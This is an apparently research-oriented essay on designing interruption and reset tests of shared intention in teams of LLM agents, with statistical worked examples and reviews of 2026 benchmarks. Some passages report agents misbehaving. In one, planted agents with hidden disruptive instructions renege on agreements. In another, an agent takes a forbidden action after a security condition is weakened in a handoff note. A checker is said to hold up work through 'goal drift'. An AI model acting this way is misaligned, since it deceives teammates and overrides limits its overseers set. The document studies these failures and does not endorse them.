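Suppose the analyst and the writer are two instances of one model. The subject could be the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training, the same in every copy), one instance, or an instance together with its memory files and tools. Philosophers similarly disagree about which of the things behind a chatbot, if any, has a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates.

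A developer who wants to know how a model tends to behave in any team has reason to choose the model's weights as the test subject. But weights don't change during a conversation, so they cannot make an agreement and later keep or break it. The philosopher David Chalmers also objects that one model behaves very differently in different contexts. And if both partners in a team run on the same weights, the test has only one subject and no partner for it.

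One instance is the closest match to a child in a single session, because it has its own history with the partner. An instance is not the same thing as the hardware it runs on, since successive steps of a conversation may run on servers in different cities, and each server handles many conversations at once. Jonathan Birch argues that even within a conversation, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next, and that this is too little. Beckmann and Butlin reply that at each token (a word or part of one), the model also draws on what it computed internally for earlier tokens. They count 64,000 such links to the preceding text by the 101st token in a mid-sized model. Clearing the context cuts those links, so an instance is well suited to an interruption test but poorly suited to tests that run over several sessions.

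An instance with its memory and tools can last longer, and it is usually what people deploy. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that the core model keeps no state of its own between uses, and so looks for an agent's identity in the prompts, memory and tools around the model. Gürcan and Challenger's *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which the agent's commitments are stored outside the model and its coherence over time is a property of the whole architecture. But a different memory tool might turn a pass into a failure, so the evaluator has to report the whole configuration. Each agent also needs some private memory, because if the partners keep everything in one shared folder, the memory belongs equally to both and does not help to tell them apart.

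In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes a position between the last two. He ties the conversational partner to a thread of memory, which can pass from one instance to the next. This view is useful when a system switches models halfway through a conversation.

The choice also affects what the evaluator is counting. Forty runs are like forty sessions with one child if the subject is the weights, and more like one session with each of forty children if the subject is the instance, although the instances are far more alike than any real children.

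### Where to keep the goal

A goal in the agent's standing instructions is the most durable, because the software normally supplies those instructions again whenever the context is renewed. But an agent that pursues such a goal may only be following instructions. An agreement that the agents reach in conversation is better evidence of a goal of their own, but it is easily lost. When a context is nearly full, most agent software has the model write a summary, discards the rest and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 20 project constraints scattered through an 88-turn conversation. Only 46% of them were intact after three rounds of compaction.

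Compaction may be especially likely to drop the joint part of a goal. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied recent frontier models on long tasks. In one task, the agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues did not study agreements between agents, but "together with the writer" is an instruction about how to work, so a summary could easily omit it while keeping "a report on the town's water supply". The evaluator should therefore finish an interruption test within one context, or read the summaries.

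External memory survives compaction, and the evaluator can inspect it. For example, Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude models keep files from one session to the next. But a file helps only if the agent reads it. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) cautions that writing a goal down doesn't ensure that everyone interprets it the same way or that it stays current, and treats maintaining a shared goal as ongoing work.

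For a short test, it is probably best to put each agent's own part in its instructions and let the agents agree on the joint goal in conversation. In a longer test, they should also write that agreement into a shared file in their own words.

### Signs without gaze or gesture

Designers of computer systems have already adapted Bratman's conditions. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, recounts that Barbara Grosz and her colleagues used them to design software agents that could collaborate, and that two groups in robotics based frameworks for human-robot teams on them. Cila uses Bratman's three marks to sort the problems of designing agents that work with people, such as delegating tasks and offering or requesting help, and turns them into eleven questions for designers. These are aids to design rather than tests of shared intention, since an agent can meet a design requirement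 to offer help just because somebody programmed it to.

Her paper contains a useful warning for testers. Bratman distinguishes responsiveness in planning from responsiveness in action. Two flatmates may agree that one will vacuum in the morning and the other will mop in the evening, and then have nothing more to do with each other. Bratman calls this prepackaged cooperation. If the analyst and the writer work this way, the analyst won't notice if the writer stops, so the task has to make them exchange material as they work.

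The table translates the signs from the experiments with children.

| Original sign | What it was evidence of | Equivalent for agents | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking back and forth between partner and apparatus | The child connects the partner's stop with the task | Opening the partner's file, then writing to the partner | Spontaneity: an agent may open the file for its own needs |
| Pointing at the partner's tool or telling her to go on | The child wants the partner to do her part | A message addressed to the partner that names the unfinished part | Novelty: the message may be a learned routine |
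| Handing the partner her object | The child wants to get the partner going again | Offering a partial result that the partner needs, such as a table | Effort: sending a table costs an agent almost nothing |
| Pushing the apparatus towards the partner | The child leaves the partner's action to the partner | A change to a shared file that prepares the partner's part, such as headings for the missing text | A clear line between preparing the partner's part and taking it over |
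| Staying in place, ready to act | The child expects the partner to resume | Choosing to wait | Posture, which shows whether the child is ready |
| Leaving the apparatus | The child has dropped the task | Ending the run or turning to other work | The pull of other toys, since an agent may have nothing else to do |
| Protesting | The child holds the stop against the partner | A message that objects to the stop | Tone of voice and facial expression |

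A 15-second stop is hard to interpret in a test of agents, because an agent may act many times in that period or not at all, depending on the software and server load. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) uses two clocks for this reason, one for the agents' reasoning and messages and one for steps in the environment. The natural unit for an interruption test is the subject's turn, in which the agent receives any new information and chooses an action. The partner then stays silent for a fixed number of the subject's turns. The evaluator must make sure that those turns occur, because many agents run only when a message arrives and so would never respond to silence.

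The agent also needs an explicit option to wait on each turn. If the software requires an action every turn, the agent can't wait by doing nothing, as a child can. It will send a message or edit a file, and the evaluator will wrongly record this as a re-engagement or an individual attempt. In *GPTNT* (2026), a game in which one agent defuses a bomb on another's advice, either player may choose an action named "do_nothing". This action carries no penalty, so that a player with nothing useful to add can wait.

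An agent that has the option to wait may still misjudge when to use it. According to work cited in *Beyond What to Say* (2026), even strong language models can work out what to say without being able to judge when to say it. The evaluator should measure how often the agent waits when its partner is working normally. The evaluator should also offer a separate option to leave the task, so that waiting and leaving can be told apart in the log.

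### What the agent stands to gain

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, distinguish two reasons for acting together. Some activities, such as tennis or a duet, are valued for being done together and cannot be done alone. In other cases, a team is only one way for individuals to get what they want, and they join because it shares the load and protects them against certain failures and misunderstandings. The toddlers' games were mostly of the first kind. But an agent works on a report because somebody has told it to, and the evaluator has no good reason to assume it enjoys the work.

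The agents therefore can't be motivated by a wish for company, so the evaluator has to give them another motive. He can score both agents on the finished report. This is realistic, but the analyst then needs the writer to score well, so anything it does could be explained as using the writer as a social tool. He can instead score each agent only on its own part. Anything the analyst does for the report as a whole is then informative, but if it does nothing, it may have had no reason to enter a partnership. He can also offer several tasks, some joint and some solitary, and let the agents choose. This is the closest of the three to play, but a preference for joint tasks may come from training.

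An outside motive, like an order, can coexist with a shared intention. In Cila's example, one flatmate cleans because he wants a clean house and the other because he hopes to find a lost earphone, and they still clean together. The difficulty is knowing whether to attribute cooperation to the agents or to their developers. As Yang and colleagues observe, developers often prescribe cooperation through a fixed workflow or encourage it with rewards, and success in such a team is mainly evidence about the developers. The obvious remedy is to remove the instruction to cooperate, but doing so requires its own controls.

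### A joint goal that needs no body

Cohen and Levesque define a joint persistent goal using only beliefs, goals and time. Beckmann and Butlin describe an interpretationist view on which any system, including an LLM agent, has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) introduces the definition with the example of a convoy. One driver leads another until the second knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. Then the second driver pulls over with engine trouble. The first concludes that the second must now know the way, and drives on. Both meant well, but nothing in their intentions required either driver to tell the other that he was dropping out, or why.

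Let x and y be the agents and p their goal, for example that the report is finished. Let q be their reason for pursuing it, perhaps that the user still wants the report. BEL(x, p) means that x believes p, and GOAL(x, p) that x has p as a goal. MB(p) means that x and y mutually believe p: each believes it, believes that the other does, and so on. ◇p means that p is true at some point from now on, and □¬p that it never will be. The agents have a joint persistent goal if they meet three conditions:

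- They mutually believe that p is not yet true: MB(¬p).
- They mutually believe that both want it to become true: MB(GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ GOAL(y, ◇p)).
- They mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal, MB(WG(x, p) ∧ WG(y, p)), and this remains so until MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q). In words, it lasts until they mutually believe that they have reached the goal, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone.

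The weak goal, WG(x, p), contains the duty to inform. Agent x has it if one of the following is true:

- x does not believe that p is true and wants it to be: ¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p).
- x believes that p is true and wants this to be mutually believed: BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(p)).
- x believes that p is impossible and wants this to be mutually believed: BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(□¬p)).
- x believes that p has become pointless and wants this to be mutually believed: BEL(x, ¬q) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(¬q)).

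The 1990 paper has only the first three cases and covers pointlessness in the clause about q. Later versions add the fourth case, as lecture slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone show.

Suppose the analyst learns that the town has destroyed the records needed for the report. The analyst can no longer aim at the report, so strictly speaking the joint persistent goal has ended. But the analyst still has the goal of making this known to the writer, and Levesque and colleagues prove that this goal lasts until the two mutually believe that the report is impossible. They also prove that a joint persistent goal an agent shares with itself is just an individual one. So if the evaluator treats the weights as the agent, a joint persistent goal shared by two instances is just an individual goal.

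Several observable acts follow from the definition, or from the joint intention that Levesque and his co-authors build on it, in which the partners also mutually believe throughout that they are acting together:

- The agents exchange something like a request and a confirmation before they start.
- An agent signals when it is the other's turn, and gives an occasional sign that it is still at work.
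- It does nothing that it believes would make the partner's part impossible.
- If the partner has difficulty, it is willing to redo its own part.
- If the partner falls silent, it does not drop the goal merely because it suspects that the partner has.
- If it finds that the goal is reached, impossible or pointless, it tells the partner before it turns to anything else.

The last two are the most useful in a test, because an agent with a separate job has little reason to do either. They also differ from what Gilbert's account predicts, because an agent with a joint persistent goal has to inform its partner but does not need permission to stop.

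The definition does not say how the agents should reach mutual belief. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* compares two systems based on the theory. In one, agents announce success at once, while in the other, called STEAM, they weigh whether a message is worth sending. Since the paper treats both as versions of the theory, an evaluator should not fail an analyst for sending no message if the shared file already shows the writer that the work is finished. Mutual belief may also be too strict a requirement. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, give an example of what looks like joint behaviour without it, and propose a variant of mutual belief tied to the agents' actions. For a test, it seems enough for the agent to make a reasonable attempt to inform its partner.

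The clause about q is a larger problem. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) criticises Cohen and Levesque for not analysing the "other reasons" for dropping a goal. If q can be anything, an agent that leaves for a better offer can claim that its reason for the goal no longer holds. The evaluator should have the agents state q when they make their agreement.

### The reset test

The third condition is about persistence, which an interruption test barely measures because the subject's context stays intact. In a reset test, the experimenter clears one agent's context partway through a joint task, leaves it only the team's records, and observes what it resumes.

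1. The analyst and the writer agree to produce the report, divide the work and keep shared records. One set-up for coding agents, *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), starts a newcomer with files for the current state, past decisions, open tasks and the handover.
2. The evaluator chooses the moment of the reset in advance. *AgentBaton* (2026), which studies how one model can take over from another, places its handovers at 30% and 75% of a completed run and restores the workspace by replaying the recorded actions.
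3. At that moment, the analyst still has some figures to finish, and the writer is stuck on a passage that needs a table outside the analyst's assigned part. Without some such gap, working for the joint goal and working on the subtask would look the same.
4. The evaluator clears the analyst's context and private memory. Its new instructions give it access to the records, but do not tell it to resume anything.
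5. For a fixed number of turns, it can work, write to the writer, wait or leave.

An analyst that finishes its figures and also deals with the writer's gap has resumed the joint goal, while one that stops after the figures has resumed only its own subtask. Reciting the joint goal should not count as resuming it, since an agent can recall the goal without acting on it. The table shows what each outcome would mean.

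| Outcome | Subject: the weights | Subject: one instance | Subject: instance with memory and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumes the joint goal | The model tends to take up a joint goal it finds in records | A successor has adopted the goal; the instance that made the agreement no longer exists | The joint goal persisted, with the records as the agent's memory |
| Resumes only its own subtask | The model tends to fall back on its assigned role | The successor has taken over a job but not a partnership | The division of labour persisted and the joint goal did not |
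| Resumes neither | The model does not take up recorded work unprompted | A newcomer that agreed to nothing has done nothing | Nothing persisted, though the writer may still be relying on the analyst |

The middle outcome resembles a known fault. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for agents that put the objective of their role above the team's overall task, such as a checker so intent on accepting only answers that are certain that it holds up the work. The last outcome is the one that the joint persistent goal forbids, because the analyst has dropped the goal without telling the writer. This does not settle whether an agent can be blamed for breaking a promise it does not remember.

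The wording of the records may cause either failure. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one agent identify a condition that blocked an action, such as a missing security approval, and passed a note about it to a second agent. When the note left the condition for someone else to handle, the condition lost its binding force in 76.7% of cases, and the second agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. In another experiment, adding a full description of the condition to the notes cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. A record saying that the two parts should "ideally" come out together might weaken a joint goal in the same way. The evaluator should run the test with several wordings of the record, including one that lists only the subtasks.

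The tester also needs runs without a reset for comparison. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models the same unfinished work and checked whether they kept to earlier decisions and avoided repeating completed steps. The best model met every requirement in 52.1% of tasks with a structured record and 57.9% with the full history, so many failures after a reset would evidently have happened anyway. The reset should also come well before the context is full, because Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that one of the company's earlier models ended tasks too early as it approached the limit.

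With children, an experimenter could compare a partner who returns after a break with a stranger who reads the same notes. This usual control is impossible with a reset analyst, which is identical to a new instance of the same model with the same instructions and records. The evaluator can instead write two versions of the records, one in which this analyst made the agreement and one in which a different analyst did. If the agent resumes the joint goal equally often with both, it is probably picking up any unfinished work it finds, regardless of the agreement.

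## Interrupting a partner in a team of AI agents

An interruption test, unlike the reset test, fits within one context. The design follows a 2012 experiment in which Warneken and colleagues varied both why the partner stopped and whether the child needed her. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues had already compared unwilling with unable partners in *Unwilling versus unable*. An adult failed to hand toys to infants, sometimes because she was teasing them and sometimes because she dropped the toy. Infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when the adult was unwilling, but six-month-olds showed no such difference.

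The effect of needing a partner is easier to isolate in agents than in toddlers. Warneken and colleagues used different games when the child needed her partner and when she did not, so any difference in her behaviour could have come from the game. With agents, the evaluator can keep the task the same and vary whether the subject needs its partner by changing only which files it has.

### The task

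Suppose the report on the town's water supply covers four districts. The analyst is the subject and the writer is the programmed partner. For each district, the writer reads scanned records, sends the readings to the analyst and drafts a paragraph. The analyst turns the readings into a table that the paragraph refers to. The evaluator scores the analyst only on its tables.

The analyst's software cannot read the scans. In the needed condition, the analyst gets the readings only from the writer. In the unneeded condition, it also receives a file of readings at the start of each district, so it can finish every table alone. The report will still lack its text if the writer doesn't return. An analyst that treats the writer as a social tool has a reason to call it back in the needed condition but not in the unneeded one.

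The model must be able to do both roles, or its failure to help the partner may only show that it did not know how. To rule this out, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) runs each task in three versions: first with the model alone and given all the information, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and then in a team where a scripted teammate creates a problem. The paper scores a model only on the tasks the model can solve alone.

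The evaluator should also check that the analyst needs the writer only in the needed condition. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called UNCOBENCH, in which a program hides each essential colleague's facts and confirms that the answer can no longer be worked out. An interruption test needs a similar check, run with no writer at all. The analyst should fail to produce the tables in the needed condition and succeed in the unneeded condition.

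### Running an episode

1. Start a new instance of the subject. Its instructions describe its own part and its available actions, including waiting and leaving, and do not mention cooperation.
2. Have the partner propose the joint goal, for example: "Shall we put this report together? I can do the text if you do the tables." Continue only if the subject agrees, and record how often it declines.
3. Let the pair complete two districts. The partner makes no mistakes and causes no delays. If the pair fails, end the episode and count it.
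4. Draw at random whether the partner will be unable or unwilling. Drawing this late ensures that episodes which end early cannot bias the comparison between the two.
5. When the subject starts on the third district, send the partner's last message and stop the partner. Its status stays "online", and the software marks the subject's messages to it as delivered.
6. Give the subject five turns. On each turn, tell it whether anything has changed and let it choose an action.
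7. Let the partner resume, so that the pair can finish the report.
8. Have two people code the five turns without knowing which condition they are reading.

The children faced up to 16 interruptions each, but one per episode is better for agents. During a second interruption, the subject would still have the first in its context, and starting a new instance is easy.

A window of one or two turns would be too short, because some models wait before they ask again. In UNCOBENCH, when a colleague missed a request, GPT-5.6 Sol's waiting alone added an average of 1.46 rounds per task. The five-turn window is a guess that a small pilot could improve.

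The partner needs a script that can handle what the subject writes during the first two districts. Wu and colleagues' scripted teammate sends only fixed lines, chosen according to how language models label each message it receives. The two main models agreed on only 81% of messages, with a third settling disagreements, so the teammate will sometimes send a line that does not quite fit. A poorly fitting line does more harm at the stop than before it, so the last message should be the same whatever the subject has just written.

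The partner should not stop without a message, because a silent agent may have crashed. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a framework for teams of coding agents that treats a teammate as dead unless it answers a fresh ping. A subject that follows a similar rule will replace a silent partner, and the evaluator will not learn whether it would have called back a partner it knew was running.

### What the last message says

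The last message has to give the reason for the stop and remind the subject whether it needs the partner. The table gives one set of messages.

| | Unable | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | "A sync error moved the District 3 scans out of my folder. I can't carry on with this district. Your table needs readings that you don't have." | "I have just moved the District 3 scans out of my folder. I won't carry on with this district. Your table needs readings that you don't have." |
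| Unneeded | "A sync error moved the District 3 scans out of my folder. I can't carry on with this district. Your table needs readings that you already have." | "I have just moved the District 3 scans out of my folder. I won't carry on with this district. Your table needs readings that you already have." |

All four messages are 27 words long. In every cell, the scans end up in a shared folder. The subject cannot read them but can move them back to the partner, just as the toddlers could hand back a train that the adult had dropped or put down.

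A less careful pair of messages might be "My file viewer keeps crashing" and "I don't feel like it". Language models have a lot of practice solving software problems, so they might reply more to the unable partner because they are interested in the fault, without any concern for the partner.

Tone is harder to match than length. The messages contain no apologies, thanks or complaints, because a model might, for example, answer an apology with reassurance that looks like re-engagement. The evaluator should write perhaps ten sets of four messages, with each message in a set giving a different reason for stopping. One group of people should rate the politeness and urgency of each message, seeing one at a time, and another group can say why they think the partner stopped. The evaluator should drop any set whose messages differ clearly in tone or in which a reason for stopping is unclear.

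A partner that says "I won't" will probably sound colder than one that says "I can't". To check whether tone explains the result, the evaluator can add some episodes in which the partner refuses in a friendly way and others in which it curtly reports an accident. If the subject still responds more to the partner that is unable to continue, tone is an unlikely explanation.

### Coding the response

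The main measure can be whether the subject tries at least once in the five turns to re-engage the partner. A message to the partner counts if it asks it to resume its part or offers help with that part. Moving the scans back also counts. The coders should also record the subject's main behaviour over the five turns, since these two kinds of measure gave very different rates for the children.

They should also note what each message asks for. "Please send me the District 3 readings" helps complete the analyst's table, whereas "Can you still write the District 3 paragraph?" helps complete the report. If the subject asks for readings only when it needs them and never mentions the text in any condition, the social tool explanation fits its behaviour well.

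Protest and encouragement need separate codes, because combining them into one score could make two real effects cancel out. The infants whom Behne and colleagues tested showed more impatience with an unwilling adult, while the toddlers in the 2012 study gave such an adult less encouragement.

A subject that carries on with its table may not have taken into account that its partner stopped. According to *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), LLM agents often keep to an obsolete plan after a teammate has visibly changed strategy. After the five turns, the evaluator can ask the subject whether its partner is still working. A wrong answer suggests that the subject missed the stop, but it could also answer correctly without having noticed the stop before being asked.

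The condition is harder to hide from coders in text than on video. The evaluator can cut the partner's last message from the transcript, but the subject may still reveal the condition by writing something like "Sorry to hear about the sync error". A program should replace such phrases with a neutral word before the coders see them. The coders can then guess which of the four cells each transcript came from. If they are right much more than a quarter of the time, the blinding has failed.

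In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), two annotators independently coded the messages between agents in 30% of the episodes with a disruptive teammate. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.89 on whether a message blamed that teammate, but 0.74 on whether it described the problem or asked for action. The disagreements were mostly about messages that did both, such as one reporting a jammed pot and asking the teammate to take over. Many attempts to re-engage a partner will also do both, so coders should be able to give one message both codes.

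The evaluator also needs episodes in which the partner never stops. Agents often send each other progress checks, and the rate of these checks in uninterrupted episodes shows how many apparent attempts at re-engagement would have occurred without the interruption. Logs from these episodes can also supply the shuffled pairs that some tests of coordination use as a baseline.

### A worked example

The following results are invented. One model completes 100 episodes in each cell, and the table shows the share in which it tries at least once to re-engage its partner.

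| | Unable | Unwilling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | 72% | 48% | 60% |
| Unneeded | 66% | 43% | 54.5% |
| Average | 69% | 45.5% | |

The model tried to re-engage an unable partner 69% of the time and an unwilling one 45.5% of the time, a difference of 23.5 percentage points. It tried to re-engage its partner 60% of the time when it needed the partner and 54.5% of the time when it did not, a difference of 5.5 points.

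Both differences compare the average of two cells with the average of the other two, so they have the same standard error. If p is the rate in a cell and n the number of episodes per cell, the standard error is

½ × √(Σ p(1 − p) / n),

where the sum is over the four cells. The values of p(1 − p) are 0.2016, 0.2496, 0.2244 and 0.2451, which add up to 0.9207. With n = 100, the standard error is ½ × √0.009207 = 0.048, or 4.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.4 points, in each direction:

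- Unable minus unwilling: 23.5 points, from about 14 to 33.
- Needed minus unneeded: 5.5 points, from about −4 to 15.

The reason for the stop clearly makes a difference. The interval for need includes zero, but also 14 points, which would be a large effect.

Suppose the evaluator decided beforehand that a difference of less than 10 points is unimportant. The usual way to show that the effect is this small is with two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a difference of 10 points or more and one against −10 or less. Both tests succeed when the 90% interval lies entirely between −10 and 10. Here, the 90% interval extends 1.645 × 4.8 = 7.9 points in each direction, from −2.4 to 13.4, so the experiment has shown neither that need matters nor that its effect is smaller than 10 points.

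Running four times as many episodes halves the standard error. With 400 per cell and the same rates, the standard error is 2.4 points and the 90% interval runs from about 1.6 to 9.4, which establishes equivalence within 10 points. The interval also excludes zero, so need would have a real effect, but one that the evaluator had decided in advance was unimportant. An evaluator who requires the 95% interval to lie within the limits would need about 440 episodes per cell, because with 400 that interval still reaches 10.2.

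These calculations assume that the larger experiment produces exactly the same rates. If the true effect of need is 5.5 points, an experiment with 400 episodes per cell has only about a 59% chance of establishing equivalence, because the observed rates vary randomly. For an 80% chance, the evaluator needs about 700 episodes per cell.

Rejecting the pure social tool explanation does not require equivalence. The explanation predicts that a subject that can finish its tables alone will hardly ever call the partner back. If similar messages appeared in 10% of episodes without a stop, the rates of 66% and 43% in the cells where the partner is not needed would already be far too high for that explanation. A general tendency to help could still explain the messages, as it could for the children.

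The example provides little evidence about whether the reason for stopping matters more when the subject needs its partner. The gap between unable and unwilling is 24 points when the partner is needed and 23 when it isn't. These gaps differ by 1 point, with a standard error of 9.6 points and a 95% interval from about −18 to 20.

### Episodes that share a task or a model

The standard error of 4.8 points assumes that all 400 episodes are independent. If many episodes use the same task, they are not independent, because some tasks make it easier to help a partner than others do. The correction depends on how the evaluator distributes the tasks across episodes.

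If each cell has its own tasks, the evaluator can multiply the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per task and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike two episodes of the same task are. Suppose each cell has 20 tasks with 5 episodes each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 1.8, so 100 episodes give about as much information as 56 independent ones. The 95% interval for the effect of the partner's reason widens to about 11 to 36 points, and the interval for the effect of need widens to about −7 to 18 points.

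Repeating the same tasks is a poor way to enlarge the experiment. Running each of the 20 tasks 20 times gives 400 episodes per cell, but the design effect rises to 4.8, so they provide only as much information as about 83 independent episodes. To match 400 independent episodes at 5 per task, the evaluator would need 720 episodes across 144 tasks in each cell.

It is better to use every task in all four cells, which the change of files makes possible. The evaluator then calculates the difference between unable and unwilling for each task, so a task's tendency to produce many messages in every cell cancels out. The spread of these differences gives the standard error. For example, if the differences for 20 tasks average 23.5 points with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 25 / √20 = 5.6. With so few tasks, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.09 instead of 1.96, giving an interval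 from about 12 to 35 points.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compare team designs this way in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They pair configurations that differ in one respect, keep only the questions that both configurations answered, and cluster standard errors by question.

Episodes are also clustered by model. If the evaluator tests five models, he has only five such clusters, too few to estimate reliably how models in general behave. He should report each model separately and limit his conclusion to those models. A pooled rate would depend heavily on which models he chose. For instance, on the tasks in which Wu and colleagues have an upset teammate withdraw, models' scores range from 2% to 56%.

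### Missing replies in UNCOBENCH

Several studies from 2026 have measured how agents respond when a teammate fails to do its part, although none used the full design. UNCOBENCH comes closest to testing a partner that has stopped. It has 1,000 groups of tasks, in which a main agent must collect facts from other agents to reach a decision. In one example, the main agent has to find out whether any of three candidates qualifies as director of a mine and calculate the successful candidate's relocation package. Separate agents hold the records on qualifications, safety certificates, background checks and pay.

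Each task has four versions with the same correct answer. In the reliable version, every colleague answers properly. In the misaligned version, one colleague gives a fact about the wrong thing, such as the April background check when the job requires the March one. In the incomplete version, one reply is true but too vague, such as "between 5 and 30 years" of experience when the job requires 12. In the missed version, one colleague overlooks the first request and sends nothing. The main agent can ask again or wait.

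Huang and colleagues tested 13 models on all 4,000 tasks. For 12 of them, a missing reply changed accuracy by at most 3.3 points compared with the reliable version. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 98.7% to 97.4%, and Claude Opus 5 from 96.7% to 95.8%. The exception was Muse-Glimmer-30B, which fell from 99.1% to 51.9%. Since a model cannot solve the task without the missing facts, a correct answer is good evidence that it asked again.

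Models were much worse at questioning a reply that looked usable. In the misaligned version, GPT-5.6 Sol followed up the faulty reply in 46.6% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 90.8%. Their accuracy was 45.8% and 90.7%, respectively. A model's persistence with a silent colleague is therefore a poor guide to how carefully it attends to what its colleagues are doing.

The high accuracy after a missing reply fits the social tool explanation. The silent colleague always holds facts that the main agent needs for its own answer, so the benchmark never tests a case where the main agent doesn't need the colleague. The colleague does not explain its silence, so the main agent cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling to reply. The agents also have no joint goal, because only the main agent has a decision to make.

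An evaluator could adapt the benchmark by having a colleague fall silent when the main agent doesn't need its reply. In the example about the mine, this could be the community relations lead, whose records play no part in the decision or the calculation. But if the main agent still asked for a reply, that might show only that it was thorough, so the colleague would also need a part in something the two were producing together.

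The benchmark does offer a way to find out why a subject fails to respond. Huang et al. gave six models increasingly specific hints, from a notice that something needed attention to an instruction about what to do. After a missing reply, five models did nearly as well without hints as with reliable colleagues. The sixth, Muse-Glimmer-30B, recovered most of its lost performance once a hint identified the unresolved exchange, which suggests that it had lost track of the request. In an interruption test, telling subjects that their partner has stopped could similarly separate those that overlook the stop from those that notice it but do not act on it.

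### An upset teammate

Wu and colleagues tested 18 models on eight aspects of teamwork, with 30 tasks for each. In the emotional intelligence tasks, a teammate who holds a key fact becomes upset and withdraws. The model has to respond to the teammate's concern and get the teammate working with it again. This is close to the cell in which the partner is needed but unwilling. At the default settings, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56%, Gemini 4 Argon 53%, GPT-6 Astra 43%, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 both 37%.

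These scores are success rates. The scripted teammate relents only if the judges label the model's messages as suitable, and a program then checks the team's final result. A model that tries repeatedly to bring the teammate back, but handles it badly, fails the task. Models may therefore have tried to re-engage the teammate much more often than they succeeded. For the same reason, the gap between these scores and those for missing replies in UNCOBENCH does not measure the effect of unwillingness.

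The initiative tasks involve something the team needs but nobody has been assigned to do, such as helping a struggling colleague. GPT-6 Astra scored 87%, while Nemotron 3 Ultra and gpt-oss-120b scored 0%. The tasks with a struggling colleague resemble the unneeded and unable cell, but the score also covers other unassigned work. Agents could be helping out of general helpfulness, which the benchmark cannot rule out because it does not compare help for a teammate with help for a stranger.

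### A disruptive teammate

Heo and colleagues studied a teammate who keeps working but does the wrong things. Four agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, prepared soup in a version of the video game Overcooked. Each had its own job and could write to the others. In three of the four conditions, one agent had hidden instructions to disrupt the work:

- The reneger agreed to requests in the chat but then did something else.
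- The misallocator took over parts of its teammates' jobs.
- The disruptor put ingredients on distant tables, so that the others had to walk further.

The disruptive agent broke the rules in about 30% of the relevant steps. There were 720 episodes, 30 for each combination of three kitchens, four conditions and two levels of instruction to monitor teammates.

Under the weaker instruction, teammates directed a correction at the reneger in 90% of episodes, the misallocator in 88% and the disruptor in 97%. They also described the problem in the same message in 61%, 54% and 31% of episodes, respectively, and added a request for a specific action in 12%, 20% and 13%.

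These figures are weak evidence of spontaneous re-engagement. When the software detected a possible problem, it prompted an agent to speak, and the prompt included "You must say something." The prompt also told the agent to ask the player responsible for the stalled step to deal with the problem. An agent that named its disruptive teammate may have been following these instructions, without any tie to that teammate.

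The actions agents took instead of correcting the teammate may be more informative. In 48.3% of the corrective messages sent in response to the reneger, the sender announced a change in its own work, such as going to serve the soup itself. In an interruption test, this would count as an individual attempt. It was a sensible response because messages had no effect on the disruptive agent's actions. In 64 of 90 episodes with the disruptor, teammates repeated the same request without adding new information.

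With a disruptive agent on the team, a stronger instruction to identify the culprit raised output from 2.7 to 4.8 soups. Elsewhere, however, the paper gives an average of 4.7 soups for the disruptor under the weaker instruction, so the size of the gain is unclear. With no disruptive agent, the stronger instruction reduced output from 8.0 to 5.0 soups, because agents treated ordinary delays as failures and kept interrupting one another. Telling the subject of an interruption test to monitor its partner would probably produce similar false alarms, which is another reason to include episodes without a stop.

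### Teammates who do not contribute

Pitre and colleagues looked for communication failures in teams that debate a question over several rounds. They ran 7,300 tasks, mostly with teams of three, five or seven agents, using open-weight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The teams gave a wrong answer in 3,543 runs, and 3,211 of those runs lasted more than one round. The researchers classified what went wrong in these 3,211 runs, often giving a run several labels.

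Only 186 failed runs, or about 6%, were labelled as having agents that contributed little or nothing. The label was more common in larger teams, at 14.7% of failed runs with seven agents and 4.4% of the others. More often, in 739 failed runs, or 23%, an agent gave no answer and the group did not recover. This happened in 37.3% of failed runs with seven agents and 20.9% of the others.

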